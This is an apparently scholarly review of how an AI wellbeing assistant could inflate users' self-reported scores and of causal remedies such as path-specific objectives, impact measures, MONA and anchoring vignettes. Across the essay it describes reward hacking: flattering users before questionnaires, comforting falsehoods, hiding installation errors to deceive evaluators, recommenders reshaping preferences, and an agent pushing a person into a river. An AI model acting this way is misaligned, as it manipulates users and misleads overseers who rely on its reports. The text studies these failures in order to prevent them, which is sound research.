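Another commenter noticed that the variant selects cases where the channel happens to have a certain value, instead of setting the channel to that value, and that an AI can exploit the difference. Suppose an assistant fixes the sleep problem for half its users, who end up at 7.0, and fails with the rest, who stay at 6.0. If everyone answered in their usual way, the average would be 6.5. If the designer scores only those who still answer in their usual way, the assistant can compliment everyone it failed to help. The compliments change how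 those users answer, so they drop out of the calculation and the average rises to 7.0. The designer therefore has to work out what all the users would have reported if they had answered in their usual way.

### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea to agents that act over many steps. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, which the agent may try to influence, and a delicate part. Part of the state is delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate with bad results. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

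It can be hard to specify a reward for a state because its possible values have no agreed ranking, or because nobody trusts the designers to write one down. In other cases a reward exists but nobody can enforce it, as when an agent can rewrite the program that would punish it for doing so. The reporting process is a state whose reward is hard to specify. Nobody can say how satisfied a person should be before they answer 8, but a compliment can easily change the level at which they do.

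A path-specific objective scores an action in three steps:

1. The designer picks a default action, such as doing nothing.
2. The designer estimates what the delicate state would have been after the default action.
3. The agent gets the reward that its chosen action would have brought with the delicate state at that value and everything else responding normally.

Let R(w, m) be the answer of a user with wellbeing w and reporting process m, and let 0 stand for doing nothing. If the reporting process is the delicate state, the credit for action a is

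R(W(a), M(0)) − R(W(0), M(0))

The first term is how the unaffected user would judge the life they actually lead. The table shows how much credit each action gets in the sleep example, depending on what the designer treats as delicate.

| Action | Nothing | Reporting process | Reporting process and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the sleep problem | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compliment before the questionnaire | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
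| Comforting falsehood | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

The falsehood gets no credit in the last column because all its effects go through the user's beliefs. But treating beliefs as delicate would also deny credit for showing a poor sleeper an accurate sleep record, and for cognitive therapy to the extent that it works by changing thoughts. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Here, deciding whether beliefs are delicate raises the dispute over gains from changed beliefs again.

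The method has the same identification problem as mediation analysis, so over several steps experiments generally can't provide the numbers it needs, though a simulation can. Even a wrong filled-in value removes the agent's incentive to change the delicate state, as long as the value doesn't depend on the agent's action. But a wrong value can still give too much credit to one action and too little to another.

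### Three ways to fill in the missing value

The most principled way to estimate the delicate state is to choose a trustworthy baseline policy and simulate what would have happened under it. If that is too difficult, the designer can assume a rule for how the state normally drifts. The simplest option is to assume the state stays at its current value, which is reasonable if it would have changed little.

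If the offset is just added to wellbeing, the choice doesn't affect the ranking of actions, because it changes every score by the same amount. The choice does matter if the reporting process determines how much each improvement counts. Suppose a user judges their life 70% by their career and 30% by their family. They are about to have a child, and without the assistant these weights would reverse within a year. The assistant can improve either their career or their family life by 2 points.

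| How the designer fills in the weights | Career and family weights | Credit for career help | Credit for family help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen value | 70% and 30% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Assumed drift, half the true amount | 50% and 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Baseline policy | 30% and 70% | 0.6 | 1.4 |

With the frozen value, the assistant would help a new parent get promoted just as they stopped caring so much about promotion. Carroll and colleagues describe this lock-in for objectives based on a person's initial standards. But people sometimes want to be held to their earlier standards. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If she later asks it to order fast food, an assistant using her frozen standards would follow her earlier instruction and refuse.

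Several of the earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with different ways of filling in the missing value.

| Proposal | Delicate state | What fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's formula | Any chosen channel | A separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces ratings | A separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function | A baseline policy |
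| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | Its present value, frozen |

### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a long path or a short one, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
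|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 point | 1 point |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10 points |
| Barge | 0 points, and the person falls in | 0 points |

An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river, took the short path and scored 10. The researchers then made the person's position the delicate state and froze it at "on the path". This made the short path worth nothing in the agent's calculation, so the agent took the long one and scored 1. In this simple setting, a penalty of 11 points for pushing the person would also have worked, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to set.

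The researchers also tried an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short path, which raised its average score to 1.43, or 0.9 with the 11-point penalty included. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt often want an agent to adapt like this to changes it didn't seek. But the agent has no reason to pull the person out. Similarly, an assistant that had accidentally made a user's answers more generous would have no reason to correct the effect.

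### A recommender whose users still changed

The second experiment used a simulation built by David Krueger and colleagues, in which neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user and earn a point for each click. Users who click come back more often, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Copies of the best-scoring networks periodically replace the worst, which favours networks that make their users' tastes more predictable.

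The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They changed the score that decided which networks to copy, and tested all three ways of filling in the preferences. The baseline policy recommended articles at random, and the assumed drift slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite type of article at every step.

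Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the baseline policy did marginally better than the other two. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed at much the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

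Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves the networks to new users at every step, did worse in the end. It slowed learning at first, and so slowed the drift, but the networks later became more accurate and changed their users more.

### Influence without a motive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They also point out that the earlier proposals implicitly depend on stability.

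A path-specific objective can still let the assistant inflate the report, as the sleep example shows. Suppose the assistant can both fix the sleep problem and compliment the user, and that the effects add up. Doing both earns 1.2 under the path-specific objective, while fixing the problem alone earns 1.0. The assistant will therefore compliment the user, because doing so adds 0.2 to the user's actual wellbeing. The report rises by 2.7, of which 1.5 is offset. The offset earns the assistant nothing, but it still misleads anyone else who relies on the report, such as a doctor.

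Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a separate impact incentive for such cases. It exists when every optimal policy changes a variable by more than a chosen amount compared with a baseline policy, whether or not the change helps the agent. For example, a recommender that ignores its effect on opinions will still show persuasive videos if those are the ones a user is most likely to click on even before being persuaded.

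An impact measure deals with this by penalising the agent for changing the variable. In the sleep example, a penalty of more than about 0.13 for each point of offset would outweigh the 0.2 and stop the compliment. But Ward, Everitt and colleagues note in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that the penalty also gives the agent a reason to keep the variable at its baseline, which could mean discouraging a user from taking up new interests. If a new friend made a user more generous in judging their life, the assistant could reduce its penalty by making the user more critical again. A path-specific objective avoids this, but Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent feedback loops such as echo chambers. Carey therefore recommends path-specific objectives where the worry is deliberate manipulation, and impact measures where designers know how the variable should behave and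 want to prevent any drift.

Whether a system has an incentive can depend on where the modeller draws its boundary. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a common design in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor picks actions that the critic scores highly. In a diagram of the actor alone, its effect on the world is a side effect, because its objective is the critic's score. But the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world to get more reward. A diagram that covers only part of the assistant and shows no incentive to influence the user's reporting is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has no such incentive.

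### Are people's reporting habits stable?

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think for themselves and others try to influence them from many directions. Reporting habits have been tested less, because few people have had much to gain from changing how others use a 0 to 10 scale, whereas campaigners have always had reasons to change how people vote.

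These habits don't look stable at the moment of answering. Gallup's political questions lowered ladder scores, and people's reports of sitting and movement drifted, even though nobody was trying to influence the answers. But a single buffer question removed most of the Gallup effect, so asking well after the last conversation could reduce accidental influence.

That wouldn't help with lasting changes in the standards people use, about which much less is known. Someone who talks to an assistant every day for years might gradually adopt its view of what makes a good life, and a month-long trial can't show whether this happens. Side effects can also come with a benefit. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm AI improved reported mood but also made people more attached to it. Even if an assistant got credit only for the real part of the improvement in mood, it would still have a reason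 to be warm, and its warmth would still make people more attached to it.

The scale of use makes this worse, because one assistant could push millions of people's standards the same way, even if each push was small and unintended. Friends, colleagues and newspapers influence a person's standards in different directions, so some of their influences cancel out. Reporting habits therefore seem too unstable for a designer to rely only on removing the incentive.

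### Variables that change together

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that freezing a variable may not stop an agent from acting as if it were manipulating that variable. In their example, a mobile game's AI matches new players with stronger opponents who carry expensive weapons, so that the new players will buy one too. To prevent this, the designer tells the AI to choose opponents based on what the player would buy if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

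This works if the opponent carries a flashy sword. The player initially knew that it is no better than a plain sword, so with that ranking restored, the AI predicts that they will buy the cheaper one. But an opponent with a mace leads the player both to overrate maces and to learn how to fight with one. These two changes always happen together, so the AI never sees a player who has learned to use a mace but still ranks the weapons as before. The data fit equally well whether players buy maces because of the new ranking or the new skill. If the AI's model attributes the purchases to the skill, freezing the ranking doesn't change the predicted purchases, and the AI will keep choosing opponents with maces.

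The compliment could cause the same problem. If every complimented user both feels slightly better and answers more generously, a model might attribute the whole rise of 1.7 to feeling better. Freezing the reporting process would then still credit the compliment with the full 1.7.

The researchers who developed the incentive framework replied that they had never meant the absence of an incentive to rule out side effects, and they adopted the term "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. A commenter showed how to freeze the player's skill as well, but each additional frozen variable makes the AI less able to do its job. The commenter noted that the designer might eventually do as well by picking opponents at random.

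The same commenter also gave an example where the method works. A site offers a user five links in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking each link about cats. They have only a 40% chance of clicking the first link about pandas, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click all the rest.

| Links | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with opinions frozen |
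|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary recommender would choose pandas because the first click changes the user's opinions. It would choose cats if those opinions were held fixed. The method works here because the model specifies exactly how the user would behave if their opinions hadn't changed. For wellbeing reports, that information would have to come from a model of how the user answers.

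### Applications and later work

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applied path-specific objectives to a simple war game in which one player can gain by misleading another. During training, the researchers removed the causal path from the first player's decision to the second player's. The first player then gained nothing by influencing the second, so it learned the honest policy.

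MONA, a more recent method, rewards each step only with a rater's immediate approval, which cuts the causal paths that run through later steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the current state and the current step's rewards. MONA therefore cuts the path through later wellbeing as well as the path through later reporting. A path-specific objective keeps the path through wellbeing, provided that someone can model that path.

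*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) separates two causes of a language model's response: the intention behind the user's prompt and artefacts unrelated to the prompt. It trains the reward model to favour responses that match the intention. This should reduce the reward for irrelevant features of a text, but the paper's causal graph has no variable for how a response changes the person who judges it.

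*Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) raises the same problem for devices that read and alter brain activity. A controller rewarded for lowering reported distress might relieve the distress or make the person less inclined to report it. The paper argues that choosing the device's objective is a moral judgment, and that a company might favor a treatment that keeps people coming back over one that satisfies them and lets them leave. That preference could also affect what the company treats as delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt left loyalty out of the delicate state because good service can earn it. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people became sadder about the conversations ending while liking the AI less, so a designer who cared about wellbeing would have good reason to treat attachment to the assistant as delicate.

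## What must a model of the user's reporting process contain?

A path-specific objective requires knowing how a user would have answered if the assistant had not affected how they answer. Direct learning requires knowing how likely each answer is at each level of wellbeing. Both therefore need a model of the reporting process. In the sleep example, the model would have to estimate the compliment's offset at close to 1.5, although nobody can observe that offset.

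### The steps to an answer

*Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (Schwarz and Strack, 1999) reviews how people answer questions about their life as a whole. People stop once enough has come to mind to form a judgment, rather than considering everything that matters to them. They compare this partial picture with some standard, or skip the comparison and go by how they feel at that moment. Then they fit the judgment to the scale and may adjust it to suit whoever is asking. What people know about their lives limits what can come to mind.

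| Step | How an assistant could affect it | Data that could estimate the effect | Wellbeing or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person knows | Choosing what to tell them | Giving information at random; comparing beliefs with records, such as a sleep sensor's | Disputed if the belief changes how they feel, otherwise reporting |
| What comes to mind | Raising a topic just before the question | Randomising the last topic | Reporting, unless they go on dwelling on it |
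| Mood while answering | Compliments, jokes, warmth | Prompts through the day; pointing out the cause of the mood to a random half | Disputed |
| Standard of comparison | Reminding them of worse times or luckier friends | Ratings of described lives; new ratings of their own past | Disputed |
| Fitting the judgment to the scale | Discussing what a 7 means | Ratings of described lives or of simple images | Reporting |
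| Editing the answer | Asking in person; saying that a high score would help | Making answers private for a random half | Reporting |

The effect of bringing something to mind can depend on how the questions are introduced, so a model can't treat it as a fixed number. In one study that Schwarz and Strack describe, the correlation between satisfaction with one's marriage and with life was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when it came second. But when the interviewer introduced the two questions together, the correlation fell to 0.18, probably because people took the life question to be about everything except their marriage. So an assistant that has just discussed a user's marriage could make the marriage count for more or less in the user's answer, depending on how the assistant introduces the questionnaire.

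How much users edit their reports may depend on whether the assistant asks the question. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had people do a task with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave better ratings when that computer asked for them than when they answered on paper or on another, identical computer. Each of the two studies had only 30 participants, who rated a computer rather than their own lives, but a user might be at least as polite to an assistant that asks whether it has helped.

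### Mood

Schwarz and Gerald Clore phoned people on sunny and rainy days, and those called on sunny days reported greater satisfaction with their lives. When the interviewer first asked in passing about the weather, the difference disappeared. The question didn't change people's mood, which the interviewer measured at the end of the call, but it seems to have stopped them from treating a gloomy mood as evidence about their whole life.

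If this is right, a model needs two arrows from mood. One goes to wellbeing, because a hedonist counts an hour of low mood as a small but real loss. The other goes to the report, because people may generalise from that hour to their whole life. In the sleep example, the compliment's 0.2 belongs to the first arrow, and much of its 1.5 could belong to the second. The division also depends on the question, since a phone prompt that asks how someone feels right now is meant to measure their mood.

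The second arrow may usually be weak. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine tests of whether mood affects judgments of life satisfaction and found little evidence that it does. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* found that putting people in a good or bad mood had little or no effect on most of their answers about work, health and personality. A designer should therefore estimate the effect for the question they use. Schwarz and Strack add that mood mostly causes random error in surveys, since different people have good and bad days at different times. The error would no longer be random if an assistant cheered everyone up just before the questionnaire.

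### Standards of comparison

The same memory can raise or lower a wellbeing report. In a 1985 experiment by Strack, Schwarz and Elisabeth Gschneidinger, people recalled three good or three bad events and then rated their lives from 1 to 11.

| Events recalled | Good events | Bad events |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| At least five years old | 7.5 | 8.5 |

People seem to have counted recent events as part of their present life and judged it against old ones. An assistant could therefore raise a wellbeing score by reminding a user of a miserable year long ago. If the effect is over in minutes, it is easy to class as an influence on reporting, but a lasting change is harder to classify.

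Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, discuss three possible causes of response shift, in which the meaning of patients' self-evaluations changes:

- Recalibration. Someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and learns what terrible pain is like. Afterwards they rate the same back pain 3.
- Reprioritisation. After a crash that permanently limits their movement, someone cares more about their relationships and less about what their body can do.
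- Reconceptualisation. After a depression, someone starts to count exhaustion as part of their mental health.

The back pain hasn't changed, so recalibration belongs in the reporting model. Reprioritisation is disputed, because Sumner's theory could count it as a gain even if the person feels no better, while a hedonist would not. Data can show how much someone's priorities have changed, but not whether a designer should subtract the effect.

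One way to measure the change is a then-test, in which people rate their past again by their present standards. Suppose a user answers 6 in January and 7 in June, but in June thinks that January was really a 5. By the then-test, the improvement is 2 points instead of 1. George Howard and colleagues introduced the method in 1979. People who had taken a course meant to make them less dogmatic had rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the course had helped. But people who expect to have improved may misremember their past as worse than it was. An assistant could exploit this by telling users how much they have improved.

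The dogmatism course also shows that real help can change how people answer. Therapy may do this too. According to *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, teaching patients about their disorder can affect how they answer questions about symptoms. So a model must allow for an offset from honest help, which the sleep example leaves out for simplicity.

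### Thresholds and vignettes

A latent-variable model treats answers as signs of an unobserved quantity. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) uses a version in which each person has an actual level of that quantity, perceives it with random error, and chooses an answer according to which thresholds the perceived level has passed. It illustrates thresholds with a survey that asks people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, young adults or children. A 45-year-old might answer "elderly" in a country where people die young and "middle-aged" in one where they live longer.

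An assistant can raise a user's reported wellbeing by raising their actual wellbeing or by lowering the thresholds for higher answers. Without further data, such a model can tell the two apart only by relying on the exact shape of its equations, which King and colleagues consider dubious.

Tests for differential item functioning identify questions that people with the same actual level of the trait being measured answer differently depending on their group. The tests come from education, where a question is suspect if equally able students from two groups have unequal chances of getting it right. For an assistant, the groups could be users who got a compliment and users who didn't. But the tests compare each question with the others, so, like the structural equation models that Verdam and colleagues describe, they can't detect the effect of a compliment that inflates every answer equally.

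King and colleagues' solution is to ask people to rate invented characters as well as themselves. In 2002 they surveyed 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico about how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party, reported less say than the Chinese did. One of the characters, Moses, lacks clean water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than his. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the characters, Mexicans rated higher than the Chinese.

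The method, called anchoring vignettes, rests on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the characters. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each character's situation in the same way, apart from random error. If people's answers are also a stretched or shifted version of the actual levels, a simple formula corrects them:

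corrected level = (own rating − low vignette) / (high vignette − low vignette)

Suppose that before the compliment, the user in the sleep example rates their own life 6.0, a lonely character in constant pain 3.0, and a healthy character with close friends 8.0. Their corrected level is (6.0 − 3.0) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 0.60. After the compliment, they rate their own life 7.7. Their new corrected level depends on how the compliment affects their ratings of the two characters.

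| Rise in both vignette ratings | Low vignette | High vignette | Corrected level | Estimated gain in wellbeing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.94 | 1.7 |

The last column is the rise from 0.60, multiplied by the 5 points between the vignettes. The correction works perfectly if the compliment makes the user equally generous to everyone, but removes nothing if it makes them generous only to themselves. A compliment about how well someone has coped seems more likely to affect their view of their own life than of a stranger's, so response consistency would probably fail.

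*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports that the economist Angus Deaton has also objected to vignette equivalence. People differ in how much they empathise with the character, and they may fill in missing details from their own lives. Benjamin and colleagues therefore also asked people to rate features of images, such as how dark a circle was. Across 3,358 online workers, they found that two numbers described each person's use of the scale well, one for how high their ratings generally are and one for how much of the scale they use.

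About three-fifths of the differences in how people used the scale were shared across different kinds of question. Asking about circles can correct only for that shared part, and an assistant might change how someone judges their life without changing how they judge a circle. How people used the scale also changed without any assistant. When participants answered again, typically seven weeks later, only 55% of the variation in how high they rated things had persisted.

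Even without any offset, the distances between answers may mislead. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found that people use wellbeing scales in a mildly non-linear way, so a step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same as a step from 8 to 9. It then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. The direction of an effect rarely changed, but estimates of how much one thing mattered compared with another were unreliable, and an assistant needs that comparison to choose between two kinds of real help.

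### What evaluators see and believe

AI researchers have modelled a different part of the process, in which people judge an AI by what they think it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when evaluators see only some of the AI's work. They compare the value of what happened with the value the evaluator would estimate from what they saw, and identify two ways for training to go wrong:

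- Deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the AI makes evaluators overestimate it more, and so looks better to them.
- Overjustification. Compared with the best policy, the AI makes evaluators underestimate it less, but does worse as a result.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an AI has to install graphics software and can hide the error messages if the installation fails. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough will rate a failure with hidden errors above one with visible errors. In their example of overjustification, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the evaluator too readily assumes that the AI skipped the job, the AI learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not have. Similarly, a wellbeing assistant might spend a user's evening going through everything that has improved, so that the user doesn't underrate the improvement,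 when the user would have been better off seeing friends.

Suppose training produces a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. Lang and colleagues prove that the trained policy must then show at least one of these two failures, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

Training can take evaluators' beliefs into account if the designer knows them. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that used the evaluators' beliefs found it in three. It failed in the fourth because feedback can leave a person's values ambiguous even when their beliefs are known. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI hid errors, so the ratings show only an average of what the two outcomes are worth to the evaluator. The AI could therefore put an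 absurdly high value on hiding errors without contradicting any rating. Where there is no such ambiguity, small enough mistakes about people's beliefs lead only to small mistakes about their values.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the approach more realistic by assuming that people judge a few broad features instead of every possible course of events:

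- true value = sum of (how far each feature is present × what it is worth to the person)
- feedback = sum of (how far the person believes it is present × what it is worth to them)

Suppose an assistant falsely says that it has booked a doctor's appointment, and the user's report rises by 0.5. A model that omits the user's beliefs would credit the assistant with 0.5. If the model includes those beliefs, it would treat the 0.5 as an estimate of what a booked appointment is worth to the user, and would give the assistant no credit because there is no appointment.

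Lang and Forré show that an inexact model can be enough, which matters because nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about. The model must be able to represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows, and the feedback must leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

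These models could help with the comforting falsehood, which changes what the user believes about their sleep. They would not catch the compliment, because it changes how the user turns beliefs into feedback, and the models treat that process as fixed. Lang and colleagues also leave out cases where the AI tells the evaluator directly how things are going, which a wellbeing assistant does in almost every conversation.

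### When the model is wrong

The middle row of the vignette table shows a partly correct model. It subtracts 0.6 for the compliment's offset, which leaves the compliment with a credit of 1.1, against 1.0 for fixing the sleep problem. The ranking stays wrong until the model subtracts at least 0.7, nearly half of the offset.

The opposite error is to count real gains in wellbeing as changes in reporting. Suppose that helping a lonely user see a friend every week raises their wellbeing by 1.2, of which 0.9 comes from better mood. Fixing their sleep raises it by 1.0, of which 0.4 comes from better mood. A model that treats every effect of mood as an effect on reporting would estimate gains of 0.3 from seeing the friend and 0.6 from better sleep, so the assistant would choose the less helpful action.

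Training makes the first kind of error worse because it selects whatever scores highest. Suppose an assistant can choose among many pleasant messages that each raise wellbeing by 0.2. The model's estimates of their offsets are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten messages to choose from, the highest score would average about 0.97, just below the 1.0 for fixing the sleep problem. With a hundred, it would average about 1.45. The assistant would then prefer a message whose offset the model underestimates, even though the model has no overall bias. When the model undervalues an action, the assistant doesn't choose it, so users lose that help, but training doesn't select for the error.

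Research on inferring what people want from their behaviour gives mixed evidence about how accurate the model of the person must be. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed these inferences much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A model that assumes they can see both will infer that they value the small reward about as much as the large one. Someone who rates a chat highly because they are thinking only about that evening could mislead an assistant in the same way.

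Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can cause a very large error about what they want. Their proof uses an artificial case in which the person behaves unexpectedly at exactly the points that appear in the data. They also prove that the expected squared error in the inferred values grows at most in proportion to the error in the model if, roughly, making an option more valuable never makes people switch away from it and later back to it. Tests with simulated biases and with people's real choices in a computer game supported this second, more optimistic result.

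That is a good reason to improve models of reporting, but it is less reassuring for a system that trains on the reports. The people in those tests weren't trying to mislead anyone, and nothing was searching for situations in which the model was wrong. An assistant that tries many messages and repeats the ones with the highest credit would be searching for those situations.

A designer can allow for error by setting limits on each action's offset and crediting only the smallest gain in wellbeing consistent with those limits. As with any ranking based on such limits, this works only if the designer can limit the offset for real help much more tightly than the offset for flattery. If both offsets can range from 0 to 2.0, the worst cases are −0.3 for the compliment and −1.0 for fixing the sleep problem. The compliment still ranks higher, and an assistant that can also do nothing, for a score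 of 0, would do nothing.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) suggests that designers may be able to limit the damage by deliberately erring in the less harmful direction. For a wellbeing assistant, that would probably mean overestimating offsets where flattery is easy. The assistant would then undervalue help that works through conversation. If a supportive talk really raises wellbeing by 1.0 but its offset could be as high as 1.2, its worst case is −0.2 and the assistant gets no credit for it. A sleep sensor can narrow the range of possible offsets for fixing a sleep problem, but nothing comparable exists for comfort or company. A cautious assistant would therefore neglect lonely or grieving users, who may need that kind of help most.
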